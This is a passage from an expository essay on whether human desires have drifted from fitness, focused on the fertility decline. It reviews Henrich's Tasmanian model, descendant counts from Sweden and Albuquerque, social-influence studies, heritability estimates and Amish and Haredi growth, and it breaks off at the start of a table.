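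Hanson agrees that deliberate correction may be the best hope. In *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture* (2026), he says it might be better to evolve deliberately than to bring back blind selection, and he finds four earlier authors who thought much the same. He complains that none of them explained how to make leaders do this instead of serving themselves and their allies. In one of his own proposals, a society would commit to measuring, a century or two from now, how much influence each of today's groups has had through its genes and culture. Traders would bet on the results, and current leaders would gain or lose as the prices moved. The prices would give people an early estimate of this influence, but traders would have as little direct evidence about long-term effects as everyone else.

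### What happened in small societies

Evidence from Tasmania, the best-known case of a small, isolated society, suggests that small societies filter less well than large ones, at least for skills. If large societies were bad at filtering out harmful values, one might expect small ones to do better.

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit had only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these, plus hundreds of specialised tools. The Tasmanians' ancestors had made more. At the Rocky Cape site, there were 3 stone tools for every bone tool about 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool about 4,000 years ago. By 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools. Henrich thinks the islanders probably also lost the ability to make warm clothing.

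He explains these losses with a model in which N people all try to copy whoever is most skilled. Most of them do worse than their model, typically by an amount α. But their mistakes and experiments vary, to a degree β, and a few people do better by luck. The average skill changes each generation by

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

In a larger population, the luckiest learner is likely to be better, and the next generation copies that person. Suppose that α is 8.5 and β is 1, as for a skill that is hard to learn. With 4,000 learners, the average skill level rises by about 0.4 a generation, but with 1,000 it falls by about 1. The skill needs roughly 2,800 learners to survive. A simpler skill, with an α of 5, needs only 84. A fall in population should therefore destroy complex skills and spare simple ones. This fits the Tasmanian record, in which stone tools slowly improved while bone tools disappeared.

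Other archaeologists have suggested that the Tasmanians gave up tools that were not worth the effort in their climate. *High Selection Pressure Promotes Increase in Cumulative Adaptive Culture*, a simulation study, lends some support to the general idea, since populations may drop traits that take too much effort to learn. Henrich replies that the foragers of Tierra del Fuego lived in a colder maritime climate and hunted many of the same kinds of animals, yet used bows, barbed spears, nets and sewn canoes. They had also stayed in contact with larger populations to the north.

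Henrich's model refutes the claim that large societies are worse at filtering everything, but it does not refute Hanson, who also thinks that large modern societies are good at improving technology. The model depends on learners recognising the most skilled person, which they can do by seeing whose arrows fly straight. Attitudes to marriage have no such easy test, so having more people to copy may not help learners find the best one.

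The Tasmanians also had at least one attitude that seems harmful. They refused the fish that Europeans offered them and were disgusted at the thought of eating it, although the waters were full of fish and they accepted other gifts. Fish bones disappear from the archaeological record about 3,800 years ago. Some researchers think the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals and that Tasmanians had never fished. Either way, they ignored a plentiful food for thousands of years, and living in small communities among their kin did not correct the habit. They had no neighbours who fished and could have replaced them, which fits Hanson's view that variety among competing groups matters more than small size.

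The anthropologist Robert Edgerton collected many other examples of lasting harmful customs in *Sick Societies* (1992), and argued against assuming that a custom is useful because it has survived in a small society. The Gebusi, who killed so many of their own people as witches, did have neighbours. These cases show that small societies can keep harmful customs for a long time, but not whether they have more of them than large societies do, because an author who looks for harmful customs will find them in societies of any size. To answer that question, researchers would have to choose customs without knowing their effects, then measure those effects in both small and large societies.

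Henrich's model also bears on Hanson's prediction that the world's population will fall and innovation will almost stop, until fast-growing religious groups such as the Amish replace today's dominant culture. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a sympathetic reply by a writer who had interviewed Hanson, calls the prediction about innovation the weakest part of his argument. It quotes Boyd, who describes Henrich's model as very stylised. In a modified version, where complicated skills take longer to learn, each addition to the population helps less than the last. Boyd also thinks that universities and research institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson answers that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant work in economics.

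### Is selection too weak or too strong?

In *The sterile society*, Edison Tan (2026) agrees with Hanson that modern societies are losing variety, but gives almost the opposite reason. He argues that competition selects too strongly for whatever does best on a measurable proxy. He thinks this produces formulaic results in popular culture, universities and city planning, and removes the variety that people would need to adapt later. The article presents his perspective but does not test it.

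Both views can be right, because they concern selection at different levels. Individuals may compete hard for qualifications and prestige while whole societies hardly compete at all. In the village example, strong selection among individuals would change norms within each village, but not necessarily in a direction that helps the village grow. Richerson and Boyd explain low fertility by this kind of selection, in which people copy those whose careers brought them prestige. Hanson accepts much of their explanation in *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, but notes that they show little interest in why nothing has corrected the trend.

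It is also unclear in what sense cultural drift would be a failure. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that if the Amish replace today's dominant culture, selection among cultures will have worked as it should. Hanson replied that people value things about their culture that would disappear with it, just as Romans who loved theirs had reason to prevent its fall. This gives people who hold those values a reason to worry, but it isn't evidence that selection has stopped. The replacement he predicts would itself be selection, though slow.

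The argument needs a clear case of a shared norm that lowers fitness and that earlier societies would have corrected. Hanson suggests possibilities such as rising mental illness and drug addiction, excessive regulation, and overspending on education and medicine, but he gives no figures showing that these leave people with fewer descendants. He regards falling fertility as the clearest example, since healthy species do not normally decline in times of plenty.

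Even there, weaker filtering is only part of Hanson's explanation. *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* lists nine ways older habits may have misfired in new conditions. For example, contraception lets people have sex without having children, and pensions replace the support that children once gave their parents. Weaker selection among cultures would not have caused these changes, but it could let them last longer. To estimate how much longer, Hanson asked five AI language models how much faster a healthy process of cultural evolution would correct such misfires. The middle answer was about 5.5 times, so a mistake that once took 50 years to correct would now take about 275. This is a guess, and the New Guinea estimates give some reason to doubt that societies ever corrected such mistakes in 50 years.

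## Is the fall in birth rates a case of desires leaving fitness behind?

Boyd and Richerson, Irons, and Hanson all regard low fertility as maladaptive, although they disagree about its cause. Much of the argument that human desires have diverged from fitness depends on this example. The evidence is better than for codes of honour or food taboos, because churches and governments have recorded births for centuries. In a few places, researchers can count the great-grandchildren of people who had small families.

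### Births per woman

Demographers usually measure fertility by the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have if, at each age, she gave birth at the rate of women of that age in a given year. The United Nations put the world's rate at about 2.3 in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990 and about five in the 1960s. National statistics offices reported rates for 2024 of 0.75 in South Korea, 1.1 in Poland and 1.4 in Sweden. In Niger the rate was still about six. Because the measure combines women of different ages in a single year, it falls when women put off having children, even if they later have as many as their mothers did.

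At the replacement level, each generation of women has just enough daughters to replace itself. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so a woman needs 2.05 children on average to have one daughter. If 98 per cent of girls live long enough to have children themselves, she needs 2.05/0.98, or about 2.1. The level is higher where more girls die young. *Transitions in Fertility for Brazilian Women* gives a general figure of 2.33, and 2.1 for most industrialised countries. The higher figure corresponds to 88 per cent of girls surviving. At South Korea's rate, and without migration, each generation would be little more than a third the size of the one before.

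These figures cannot show whether small families lower fitness, which depends on how many descendants the same people would have had with larger ones.

### Why wealth makes low fertility puzzling

Animals generally have more young when food is plentiful, and people once did something similar. Kaplan and Lancaster (2003) report that wealthier people in premodern Europe were more likely to marry, married younger and had more children. Then living standards rose enormously and families shrank. Lam (2003), in *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility*, thinks there may be no bigger challenge for any theory of human fertility than explaining this.

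The relationship between status and family size within societies changed too. According to Liu and Lummaa (2013), evolutionary biologists became interested in this after 1986, when Daniel Vining pointed out that high-status families in modern societies did not use their extra resources to have more children. In some places they have fewer. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* describes a group of Chilean women past childbearing age who had 2.7 children on average. Women of higher social position had fewer.

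One possible explanation is that parents have fewer children so that they can invest more in each. The ornithologist David Lack argued in the 1940s that birds tend to lay the number of eggs that produces the most surviving young, because a parent with too many chicks cannot feed them all. Similarly, human parents who have two children instead of four can spend more on each child's schooling. This raises the parents' fitness only if the two children eventually leave more descendants than the four would have. If this explanation is right, people with medium-sized families should have the most grandchildren, or at least the most descendants in later generations.

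Another explanation is that modern contraception lets people satisfy an evolved desire for sex without having children. If contraception is the main cause, fertility should stay high until effective methods arrive and then fall wherever people can get them.

Alternatively, a preference for small families may have spread from person to person. In that case, a woman's fertility should depend on the people around her as well as on her own schooling and income. Fertility might also differ between neighbouring regions with similar economies if their residents speak different languages, because people learn less from those they cannot talk to.

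### Do small families have more descendants later?

A 1995 study of 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and his colleagues tested whether having few children maximises the number of grandchildren. The children of men with smaller families had more education and higher incomes, but they did not make up for their small numbers by having larger families themselves. The most common family size was two, although the men with the most children had the most grandchildren.

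Parents in Albuquerque therefore faced a trade-off between the number of their children and how well each child did, but having a small family brought more money and education, not more descendants. Kaplan proposed that people evolved to strive for status and wealth, for themselves and their children, because these once led to more surviving descendants. In a modern economy, parents can keep improving a child's prospects by spending more on education. Kaplan and Lancaster report that in 1958 American men with a graduate education earned about 2.3 times as much as men with only an elementary education, and in 1990 more than 3.5 times as much. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) conclude that people now produce and consume more wealth, and have fewer children, than would maximise their fitness.

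Counting the men's descendants at the grandchildren might have been too early. If wealth passes down a family, having fewer children could lead to more descendants after several generations. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson tested this in Sweden in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (2012). They also thought the Albuquerque sample might be biased, and it included only men.

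Their study covered 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. The researchers used Swedish registers to trace 96 per cent of the original births, and all their registered descendants, up to 2009. They recorded the size and social position of the family each person grew up in. For each person, and for their children and grandchildren, they also recorded school marks, university entry, income, survival, marriage and number of children.

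Growing up in a small family had clear advantages. People from families of one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher than people from families of seven or more, enough to move an average pupil past about 13 per cent of the others. Their incomes were 0.21 standard deviations higher, and they were much more likely to go to university. These comparisons took account of the parents' social position. The benefits were greatest for children whose parents were well off, and most were still detectable two generations later.

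The researchers then estimated each person's fitness. They worked out how many more children each living descendant could expect to have, given their age, sex and existing children, multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the original person, and added up the results. A granddaughter who could expect one more child, for example, added 0.25 to the total.

Estimated fitness rose in an almost straight line with the number of children a person had, and it kept rising even among the largest families. This was true for people of both higher and lower social position. The number of children alone accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in estimated fitness. People in the study had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than the number that would have left the most descendants.

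Their parents did not gain by having small families either. People from families of seven or more had slightly higher estimated fitness than people from families of one or two. High social position helped a little. People whose parents had professional jobs had somewhat more children than those whose parents were unskilled workers, mainly because fewer of the men were childless. This is an exception to the usual pattern, but the advantage did not keep growing in later generations.

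The main weakness of both studies is that nobody assigned people a number of children at random. People who had many may have been unusually healthy or fond of family life, and their children may have inherited these traits. Kaplan and Lancaster describe a similar problem in studies of other animals. The young of mothers with many offspring often survive best, because these mothers are in better condition. When researchers change the number of young experimentally, the relationship reverses.

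A hidden disadvantage of this kind would have to be very large to overturn the Swedish result. For two children to produce as many grandchildren as four, each of the two would need to have twice as many children. Better survival could not make up much of the difference, since nearly all Swedish children now live to adulthood. A delayed advantage is also unlikely, because the educational benefit was fading well before it had produced any extra descendants. Parents' family size accounted for 2.0 per cent of the variation in their children's education, 1.1 per cent in their grandchildren's and 0.3 per cent in their great-grandchildren's.

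Some theorists suggest that small, wealthy families might do better than larger ones after a famine or an economic collapse. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reports that researchers who modelled this found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which such families outlasted those who had children earlier and had more of them. The evidence from Sweden and New Mexico is consistent with that result, although the Swedish evidence comes from one region of a country with a generous welfare state and can't settle the matter for everyone.

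### When fewer births cost little

In poor families, having more children can reduce how many children each of them goes on to have. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) studied three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern healthcare. Among landless families, each extra birth added less to a mother's fitness as her family grew, because a smaller share of her children survived to have children of their own. The study did not find this among landowning families.

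The early stages of the fall in fertility may also have done little to reduce people's fitness. Liu, Rotkirch and Lummaa (2012), in *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, used church records and genealogies to follow 1,947 Finnish mothers whose first births fell between 1880 and 1979. The average number of births per mother fell by more than half, but the average number of her children who went on to have children stayed close to two.

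| Decade of first birth | Births per mother | Children surviving to 15 | Children who had children | Such children per mother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880s | 5.3 | 73% | 37% | 2.0 |
| 1910s | 4.5 | 85% | 58% | 2.4 |
| 1940s | 2.6 | 93% | 56% | 1.6 |
| 1970s | 2.1 | 99% | 96% | 1.8 |

Liu and her colleagues suggest that mothers had as many children as they needed to be fairly sure of raising at least one. If each child's survival is independent of the others', the chance that a mother loses all n of her children is

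(1 − s)ⁿ

where s is the chance that a child survives to 15. With the survival rate of the 1880s, a mother of two had about a 7 per cent chance of losing both, and a mother of five had about one chance in 700 of losing them all. With the survival rate of the 1970s, a mother of two had one chance in 10,000. She no longer needed a large family as insurance.

The figures are incomplete because, for about two-thirds of the mothers, Liu and colleagues could not establish whether every child had gone on to have children. The 96 per cent in the last row is probably too high, because they left out mothers from the later decades whose children might still have become parents.

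More importantly, a steady two children per mother who went on to reproduce does not mean that Finnish mothers were maximising their fitness. A mother in the 1970s who had five children could expect nearly all of them to survive, so stopping at two probably reduced her number of descendants far more than it would have for a mother in the 1880s.

### Is contraception to blame?

Contraception makes it easier to have a small family, but fertility began to fall in parts of Europe roughly two centuries before the pill. Many couples evidently limited births through abstinence or withdrawal. In many parts of sub-Saharan Africa, women can get modern contraceptives but still have large families on average. Alvergne and Stevens (2021), in *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics*, therefore conclude that modern contraception is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fall in fertility.

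Withdrawal and abstinence are hard to reconcile with the simple account that people want sex and children follow from it. A couple who interrupt sex, or go without it, to avoid a pregnancy must have a reason for wanting fewer children that outweighs the immediate pleasure. Even the pill reduces births only if women want to take it. So contraception explains how people can easily satisfy a desire for a small family, but it doesn't explain where that desire came from.

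Contraception does not always reduce fitness. Alvergne and Stevens report that women in rural Gambia have used it to recover between births and prepare their bodies for future pregnancies. A woman who waits an extra year may have at least as many healthy children as she would have had otherwise.

Mismatch could still be the right explanation in a broader form. Kaplan's account is also a kind of mismatch, in which the new conditions are schools and wages rather than the pill. Colleran notes that there has been almost no theoretical work on the simpler version, in which people evolved to seek sex and status rather than a particular family size. The pill is more reliable and easier to use than older methods, so it plausibly made very low fertility easier to sustain. To show how much it contributed, researchers would need to compare places that differed only in access to it.

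### Did small families spread by example?

The best evidence for social influence comes from a farming area in southern Poland. For *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2014), Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues interviewed 1,995 women in 21 villages and one town, all within about 30 square kilometres. The communities shared a religion and ethnic background and had similar economies. Women aged 45 and over had 3.8 children on average, which was high for Poland, but community averages ranged from 3.0 to 4.8.

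More educated women had fewer children, as they do almost everywhere. A woman whose education was one standard deviation above her community's average had 13 per cent fewer children. An increase of one standard deviation in the community's average education also went with 18 per cent fewer children per woman, whatever her own education. The study's model predicted 3.25 children for a woman in the least educated community and 1.64 for a similar woman in the most educated one.

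These calculations adjusted for wealth, population density, farming and involvement in the market economy. The difference between communities came mostly from women without university degrees, who had fewer children where more of their neighbours had degrees. Colleran and her colleagues found no evidence that the most educated women reduced their childbearing most in the most educated places, as would be expected if competition to raise highly educated children were the main cause.

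They also asked women about the people they dealt with. In more educated communities, women's contacts had more education, even after accounting for the woman's own education. Nearly half the contacts lived elsewhere. These ties would let women with little education learn the preferences of people with more. The model of the demanding career requires this kind of learning for a value to spread despite reducing its holders' fertility.

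The study did not observe anyone adopting a preference, however. An ambitious woman may choose educated friends and also want few children, without the friends having changed her mind. Villages with more educated people may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure, such as having better schools or easier access to jobs. And educated neighbours may raise people's standards for what a child needs, in which case a mother who has fewer children is responding to both a social norm and the higher cost of raising each child. The evidence that neighbours' education matters is stronger than the evidence that it matters more than a woman's own, because the margins of error overlap: roughly 10 to 26 per cent for neighbours' education and 8 to 19 per cent for her own.

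Television offers a better way to separate influence from choice of friends. Brazil's fertility fell from 6.2 children per woman in 1960 to 1.9 in 2009, and during part of that period the Globo television network spread across the country. Its soap operas, or novelas, mostly showed small families, and many of the leading female characters had no children. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), by the economists Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea, compares areas that Globo's signal reached in different years. It reports that women had fewer children after the signal arrived than women in areas it had not yet reached. The effect was strongest among poorer women and those in the middle and later part of their childbearing years, which suggests that women were stopping sooner rather than starting later.

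La Ferrara and her colleagues also found that parents in areas with the signal were more likely to name their children after characters in the novelas, so viewers were taking more from the programmes than entertainment. *Mobilising Zionist and philo-Semitic sentiments through melodrama* likewise describes Brazilian viewers adopting characters' slang, mannerisms and names. This makes it less likely that television reduced births simply by giving people something else to do in the evening. Globo may have expanded first into places where fertility was about to fall anyway, but La Ferrara's team looked for signs of this and did not think it explained their result. Fertility also fell in countries that never saw the novelas, so they can only have sped up a decline that had other causes too.

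The influence of relatives is harder to interpret. *Family and Fertility* (Mathews and Sear, 2013) used British Household Panel Study interviews from 1992 to 2003 to test whether relatives' encouragement and practical help affected births. It followed mothers with one child and checked whether each had a second between 9 and 27 months after an interview. The delay ensured that relatives were not responding to a pregnancy already under way.

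Mothers were more likely to have a second child if relatives looked after the first while the mother worked, and also if they had more relatives whom they felt close to and heard from on most days. The two effects appeared to be independent, and both were statistically significant after controlling for income, education, working hours and the number of other close contacts. Only the effect of frequent contact fits the idea that relatives pass on encouragement, because help with childcare makes a second child cheaper whether or not anyone encourages the mother to have one.

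Women who want large families may choose to stay close to their relatives, and women with help may have a second child sooner without having more children in the end. An earlier German study that Mathews and Sear cite found that childcare from relatives made no difference to second births. In Poland, women in educated communities did not have a smaller share of relatives among their contacts, so the loss of kin cannot explain the differences between communities. Alvergne and Stevens cite a study in Tanzania in which women with relatives on their mother's side were more likely to use contraception. Relatives seem to affect fertility, but they do not always increase it.

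Together, these studies provide good evidence that people's family size depends partly on what they see others do. They provide much weaker evidence that people copy the small families of those they admire. Alvergne and Stevens say there is still no direct causal evidence of such copying.

### Origin, spread and maintenance

Colleran argues that researchers should ask separately how low fertility began, how it spread and why it has lasted, instead of looking for one cause. People cannot copy small families before anyone has them, so the first couples to have them must have had another reason, such as the falling risk that their children would die, the rising value of education or the wish to pass on a farm intact. The influence of neighbours and television can explain why fertility also fell among people whose circumstances had changed less.

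Once small families are common, the costs that first made them attractive may no longer be the main reason people have them. By then, ways of life have adapted to small families, and reliable contraception makes it easy to keep families small. Colleran cites models in which new lifestyles that reduce fertility appear faster than selection can act against them.

The Polish study fits well with the idea that low fertility spreads. But it started with communities where many women already had small families, so it could not show why the first women chose to have them. The Albuquerque study addresses that question more directly by linking low fertility to children's education and income, though it took place long after American fertility had fallen. Neither study shows how much each cause contributed to the whole decline.

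The division also affects what counts as a change of desire. Parents who had fewer children because more survived may have wanted much the same thing as before, a certain number of living children. Parents who had fewer so that they could send them to university were acting on an old desire for their children's success, with a new result. But when women in a village come to see two children as the right number, they have acquired a different value. All three reasons for having fewer children can lower fitness under modern conditions, and the Swedish study suggests that they usually do in a rich country.

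### What people want and what they can afford

Some people have fewer children than they want. The United Nations Population Fund's *State of World Population* report for 2025 includes a survey of more than 14,000 adults in 14 countries. Thirty-nine per cent said that money had kept them, or would probably keep them, from having as many children as they wanted. The figure was 58 per cent in South Korea and 19 per cent in Sweden. Among people over 50, who had mostly finished having children, 31 per cent said they had had fewer than they wanted. A couple who want three children but stop at one because they cannot afford a larger flat still want more children.

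*Current global status of male reproductive health* lists the costs of housing and of raising children among the likely causes of falling fertility, along with people delaying children until their careers are secure. Paid work also raises the cost of a child, because a parent who stays at home gives up wages and perhaps promotion. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* adds that children in modern economies take longer to educate, have fewer relatives nearby to look after them, and no longer work to help cover their own costs.

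But what people can afford depends partly on what they think a child should have. Lawson and Mace (2010), in *Optimizing Modern Family Size*, studied how British mothers perceived the economic cost of children. Going from one child to two felt most costly to poorer and less educated mothers, while each further child felt most costly to richer and better educated mothers. A family that expects to pay for private lessons and a bedroom for each child may find a third child too expensive on an income that would have supported six in its grandparents' day.

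Economists disagree about how far costs explain the recent decline. In *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (2025), Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine review the evidence and conclude that short-term changes in incomes and prices cannot account for it. They point to rising childlessness and suggest that parenthood has become less important to adults relative to other things they want to do, influenced by both norms and economic opportunities. This is consistent with the UN survey, because someone may sincerely want a second child but want a career, free time and a home in an expensive city more. If she says she had fewer children than she wanted, she may mean that she would have liked another if it had not required giving up any of these.

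Some people also have more children than they want. Alvergne and Stevens cite an estimate of more than 30 million unintended pregnancies among women not using contraception. If everyone had exactly the family they wanted, fertility would rise in some places and fall in others.

Researchers still disagree about whether having fewer children could lead to more descendants in the long run. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, a 2025 review, presents low fertility in competitive societies as an attempt to maximise children's long-term reproductive success. It also acknowledges research that finds an advantage in having more children and investing less in each. The review has no new count of descendants to compare with the Swedish one.

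Costs and unmet wishes for children help to explain why fertility in many countries has fallen below replacement, but they explain much less of the gap between current fertility and the level that would maximise fitness. In surveys in Europe and North America, people most often say that two children would be ideal. If they all had two, most of these populations would come close to replacing themselves. But the Swedish evidence suggests that a couple who had four would leave roughly twice as many descendants as a couple who had two.

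## Will natural selection bring desires back into line with fitness?

If a preference for small families lowers fitness and is partly heritable, people who have it should make up a smaller share of each generation. The gap between desires and fitness could then close without deliberate effort. How soon this happens depends on how strongly genes influence family size and how long people's surroundings stay the same.

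### Why contraception gives selection something to act on

In a village where nobody limits births, two women marry at the same age. One longs for a large family and the other would be content with one child. Both may have six or seven births, depending on their health and how long they breastfeed. Their wishes hardly affect how many descendants they leave, so selection can do little to change those wishes. If both can get the pill, the first woman may have five children and the second only one. The wish for children then matters a great deal to fitness, and selection should favour it if it is heritable.

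Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*, make a broader version of this argument. Selection tends to remove genetic variation in traits closely tied to fitness, because the most successful variants replace the others. When conditions change, variation that had no effect on fitness can start to affect it. Collins and Page suggest that the wish for children, conscientiousness, the ability to attract a partner and physical fertility might all affect family size today, but do not claim to know which matters most.

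### One generation of selection

Plant and animal breeders predict the effect of selection with a formula called the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

R is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. S, the selection differential, is the trait's average among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus its average in the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences between people.

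Suppose that of 100 couples, 20 have no children, 20 have one, 30 have two, 20 have three and 10 have four. They have 180 children in all, an average of 1.8 per couple. But the average child comes from a family of 2.67, because large families contain more children and childless couples contribute none. S is the difference, 0.87. If h² is 0.3, then R is 0.3 × 0.87, or about 0.26, and the next generation should have about 2.06 children per couple. This assumes nothing else affecting family size changes.

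### Does family size run in families?

In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher found that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had, and 0.11 more for each extra child her grandmother had. A daughter gets half her genes from her mother and about a quarter from each grandmother. If genes alone caused the resemblance, the two figures should be h²/2 and h²/4, where h² is the heritability, and both give an h² of roughly 0.4. If daughters had simply copied the size of their mothers' families, the grandmother's figure would have been nearer 0.21 × 0.21, or 0.04. But a religion shared by all three women could produce the same pattern as genes.

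Studies of twins help separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing, because identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half. Collins and Page describe a Danish study in which the heritability of women's family size was close to zero before fertility began to fall and 0.4 to 0.5 during the decline. They put most modern estimates between 0.2 and 0.4. An American study found heritabilities between 0.24 and 0.76 for the number of children people wanted, thought ideal or expected to have.

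A heritability of 0.3 is compatible with a fairly weak resemblance between parents and children, because genes alone would produce a correlation of about 0.15 between mothers and daughters. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* reports correlations between 0.04 and 0.21 from an early study of the British upper classes.

The resemblance between parents' and children's family sizes also changes over time. In France, it was twice as strong for women born in the late 1920s as for women born in the 1960s, according to *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related*. Most earlier studies in rich countries had found it stable or growing. A forecast that holds heritability constant for a century therefore depends on a resemblance that has already changed within a few decades.

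For selection to strengthen the wish for children, the same genes must also influence both that wish and the number of children people have. It is not enough for each to be heritable. If people have large families mainly because they marry young, selection will favour marrying young and may leave the wish for children unchanged.

### What is selection favouring now?

Geneticists can look for selection directly in DNA. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) studied 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. They gave each person a polygenic score for education, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants associated with longer education. The score accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation in Icelanders' education, but each standard deviation increase in it was associated with 0.084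 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men.

Women in the study had 2.84 children on average, and each parent passes on half of their genes, so the effect among mothers lowers the next generation's average score by (0.084/2)/2.84, or about 0.015 standard deviations. The same calculation for fathers gives about 0.010. People with high scores also had their children later, which brings the total to roughly 0.03 standard deviations a generation. A person with an average score would be at about the 51st percentile of the next generation. The actual scores of Icelanders born since 1940 fell at about this rate. Kong and colleagues estimate that the full genetic influence on education could be declining two to three times as fast, if the variants they could not measure affect childbearing in the same way.

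Selection in Iceland may have favoured people who started having children early, whether or not they wanted more children than their neighbours. Among women, the whole difference in number of children came from births at 21 or younger. Women with high scores also had fewer children between 22 and 30, but made up for this after 30. Kong and colleagues suspect that the score partly reflects a tendency to plan ahead and wait for rewards.

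The variants' effects are also uncertain. *'Dysgenic fertility' is an ideological, not a scientific, concept* warns that a polygenic score can correlate with a trait without causing it, because parents pass on culture and advantages along with genes. This makes it harder to predict how people will change as the variants' frequency changes, though it doesn't cast doubt on the change in frequency itself.

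In *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection*, Mathieson and colleagues (2023) used data on 785,604 people of European ancestry and found 43 regions of the genome linked to number of children or to childlessness. Many of these regions also influence puberty, sex hormones, endometriosis, age at first birth or age at menopause. Apart from age at first birth, these traits mostly concern physical fertility, so selection on them could raise births without changing what people want.

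Meitern and Hõrak (2025), in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, show that other changes can easily hide the effect of selection. In every educational group, mothers who started earlier had more children. Among women with university-level education, the standardised selection differential for age at first birth was −0.14. If, for illustration, the heritability were 0.2 and the standard deviation five years, selection would bring first births forward by 0.2 × 0.14 × 5 years, or about seven weeks, each generation. Yet the average age at first birth in this group rose from 24.4 for women born in 1966 to 27.4 for women born in 1977.

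Housing may be part of the explanation. Under Soviet rule, young couples had a better chance of getting a flat if they had a child. That incentive for early parenthood ended with the Soviet system, but women who started early still had more children than those who started later.

The direction of selection can also vary. Estonian women with only primary education had more children than women with university-level education. Among men the pattern was reversed, though the records probably miss some children of less educated men. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* reports that industrialisation reversed the link between wealth and family size in many countries. Selection could therefore have favoured a heritable trait that helped people become rich in one century and acted against it in the next.

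### Two models of future birth rates

The United Nations assumes in its forecasts that fertility in each country will eventually settle around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with the breeder's equation, using a heritability of 0.3. They forecast an average of 2.21 children per woman at the end of the century, compared with 1.82 under the UN's method. In their forecast, world population reaches 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion, and European fertility rises to 2.46.

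Collins and Page also assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that arises when births happen at random around a fixed average. In this distribution, the average child comes from a family one child larger than the average family, whatever that average is. S is therefore always 1, and fertility in the model rises by 0.3 children every generation. European women had about 1.6 children in 2010–15. Adding 0.3 for every 30 years gives 2.45 by the end of the century, almost exactly the forecast.

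The predicted rise in fertility has not happened so far. First Things' *Fertility Is Going to Go Up* quotes an earlier paper by Collins and Oliver Richards, who proposed that a then-recent increase in rich countries was the start of a broad return to fertility above replacement. Rates in most of those countries soon fell again, and Europe's is now about 1.4. This does not refute the argument about selection, which predicts a gain of only 0.1 in a decade, but other influences have clearly been stronger.

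*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) offers a reason why this might continue. In its model, people inherit preferences from their parents but learn lifestyles from the people around them. Fertility may at first be high only because nobody has an example of a low-fertility lifestyle to follow. Once such a lifestyle appears, it spreads quickly among people whose preferences it suits, and fertility drops. Those who still prefer large families then have more children, who tend to share their preference, and fertility recovers.

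The recovery depends on how often new lifestyles appear. Suppose selection raises fertility by 0.3 children a generation, but each generation also adopts a new way of life that lowers it by 0.4. Fertility then falls by 0.1 a generation, even though selection still favors higher fertility. In another model, from *Evolutionary dynamics of culturally transmitted, fertility-reducing traits* (Wodarz, Stipp and colleagues, 2020), fertility falls substantially within one to three generations, which gives selection little time to respond.

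Collins and Page acknowledge that their forecast assumes no new lifestyles or other shocks. They reply that people are already free to have as few children as they like, and that the growing part of the population is made up of people who have large families anyway. A new lifestyle would have to reduce births in a way these people do not already resist.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on what kind of resistance selection favours. A strong wish for children might protect people's fertility against careers, cheap travel and whatever comes next. But if some people have large families only because they dislike school or distrust the pill, a new form of entertainment might reduce their births as much as anyone's. The heritability of family size does not distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need to follow families through several changes in lifestyle and see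 whether the same ones kept having many children.

Even if selection brings desires back into line with fitness, the population may keep shrinking, because the people with the largest families may still have too few children to replace themselves.

### The Amish and the Haredim

Some groups in rich societies already have large families. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimated that North America had about 400,000 Amish in 2024, up from about 178,000 in 2000. It attributes this growth to an average of five or more children per family and to the 85 per cent or more of young people who join the church as adults.

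The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, are a larger group. The Israel Democracy Institute put their number in Israel at about 1.4 million in 2024, around 14 per cent of the population. Haredi women have between six and seven children on average, down from more than seven in the early 2000s. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2016, more than nine in ten Israeli Jews raised Haredi still described themselves as Haredi.

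In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson predicts that such groups will take over, because their populations have doubled every 20 years. At that rate, a population of 400,000 would grow to about 410 million in 200 years. If it doubled every 30 years, it would reach only about 41 million.

A fall in retention, the share of children who stay in the group, would be enough to cause this difference. If nearly all children survive and no outsiders join, a group grows each generation by a factor of

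(n/2) × k

where n is the number of children per woman and k is retention. Suppose that women have six children, at an average age of 27.

| Share of children who stay | Growth per generation | Doubling time | Population after 200 years, from 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
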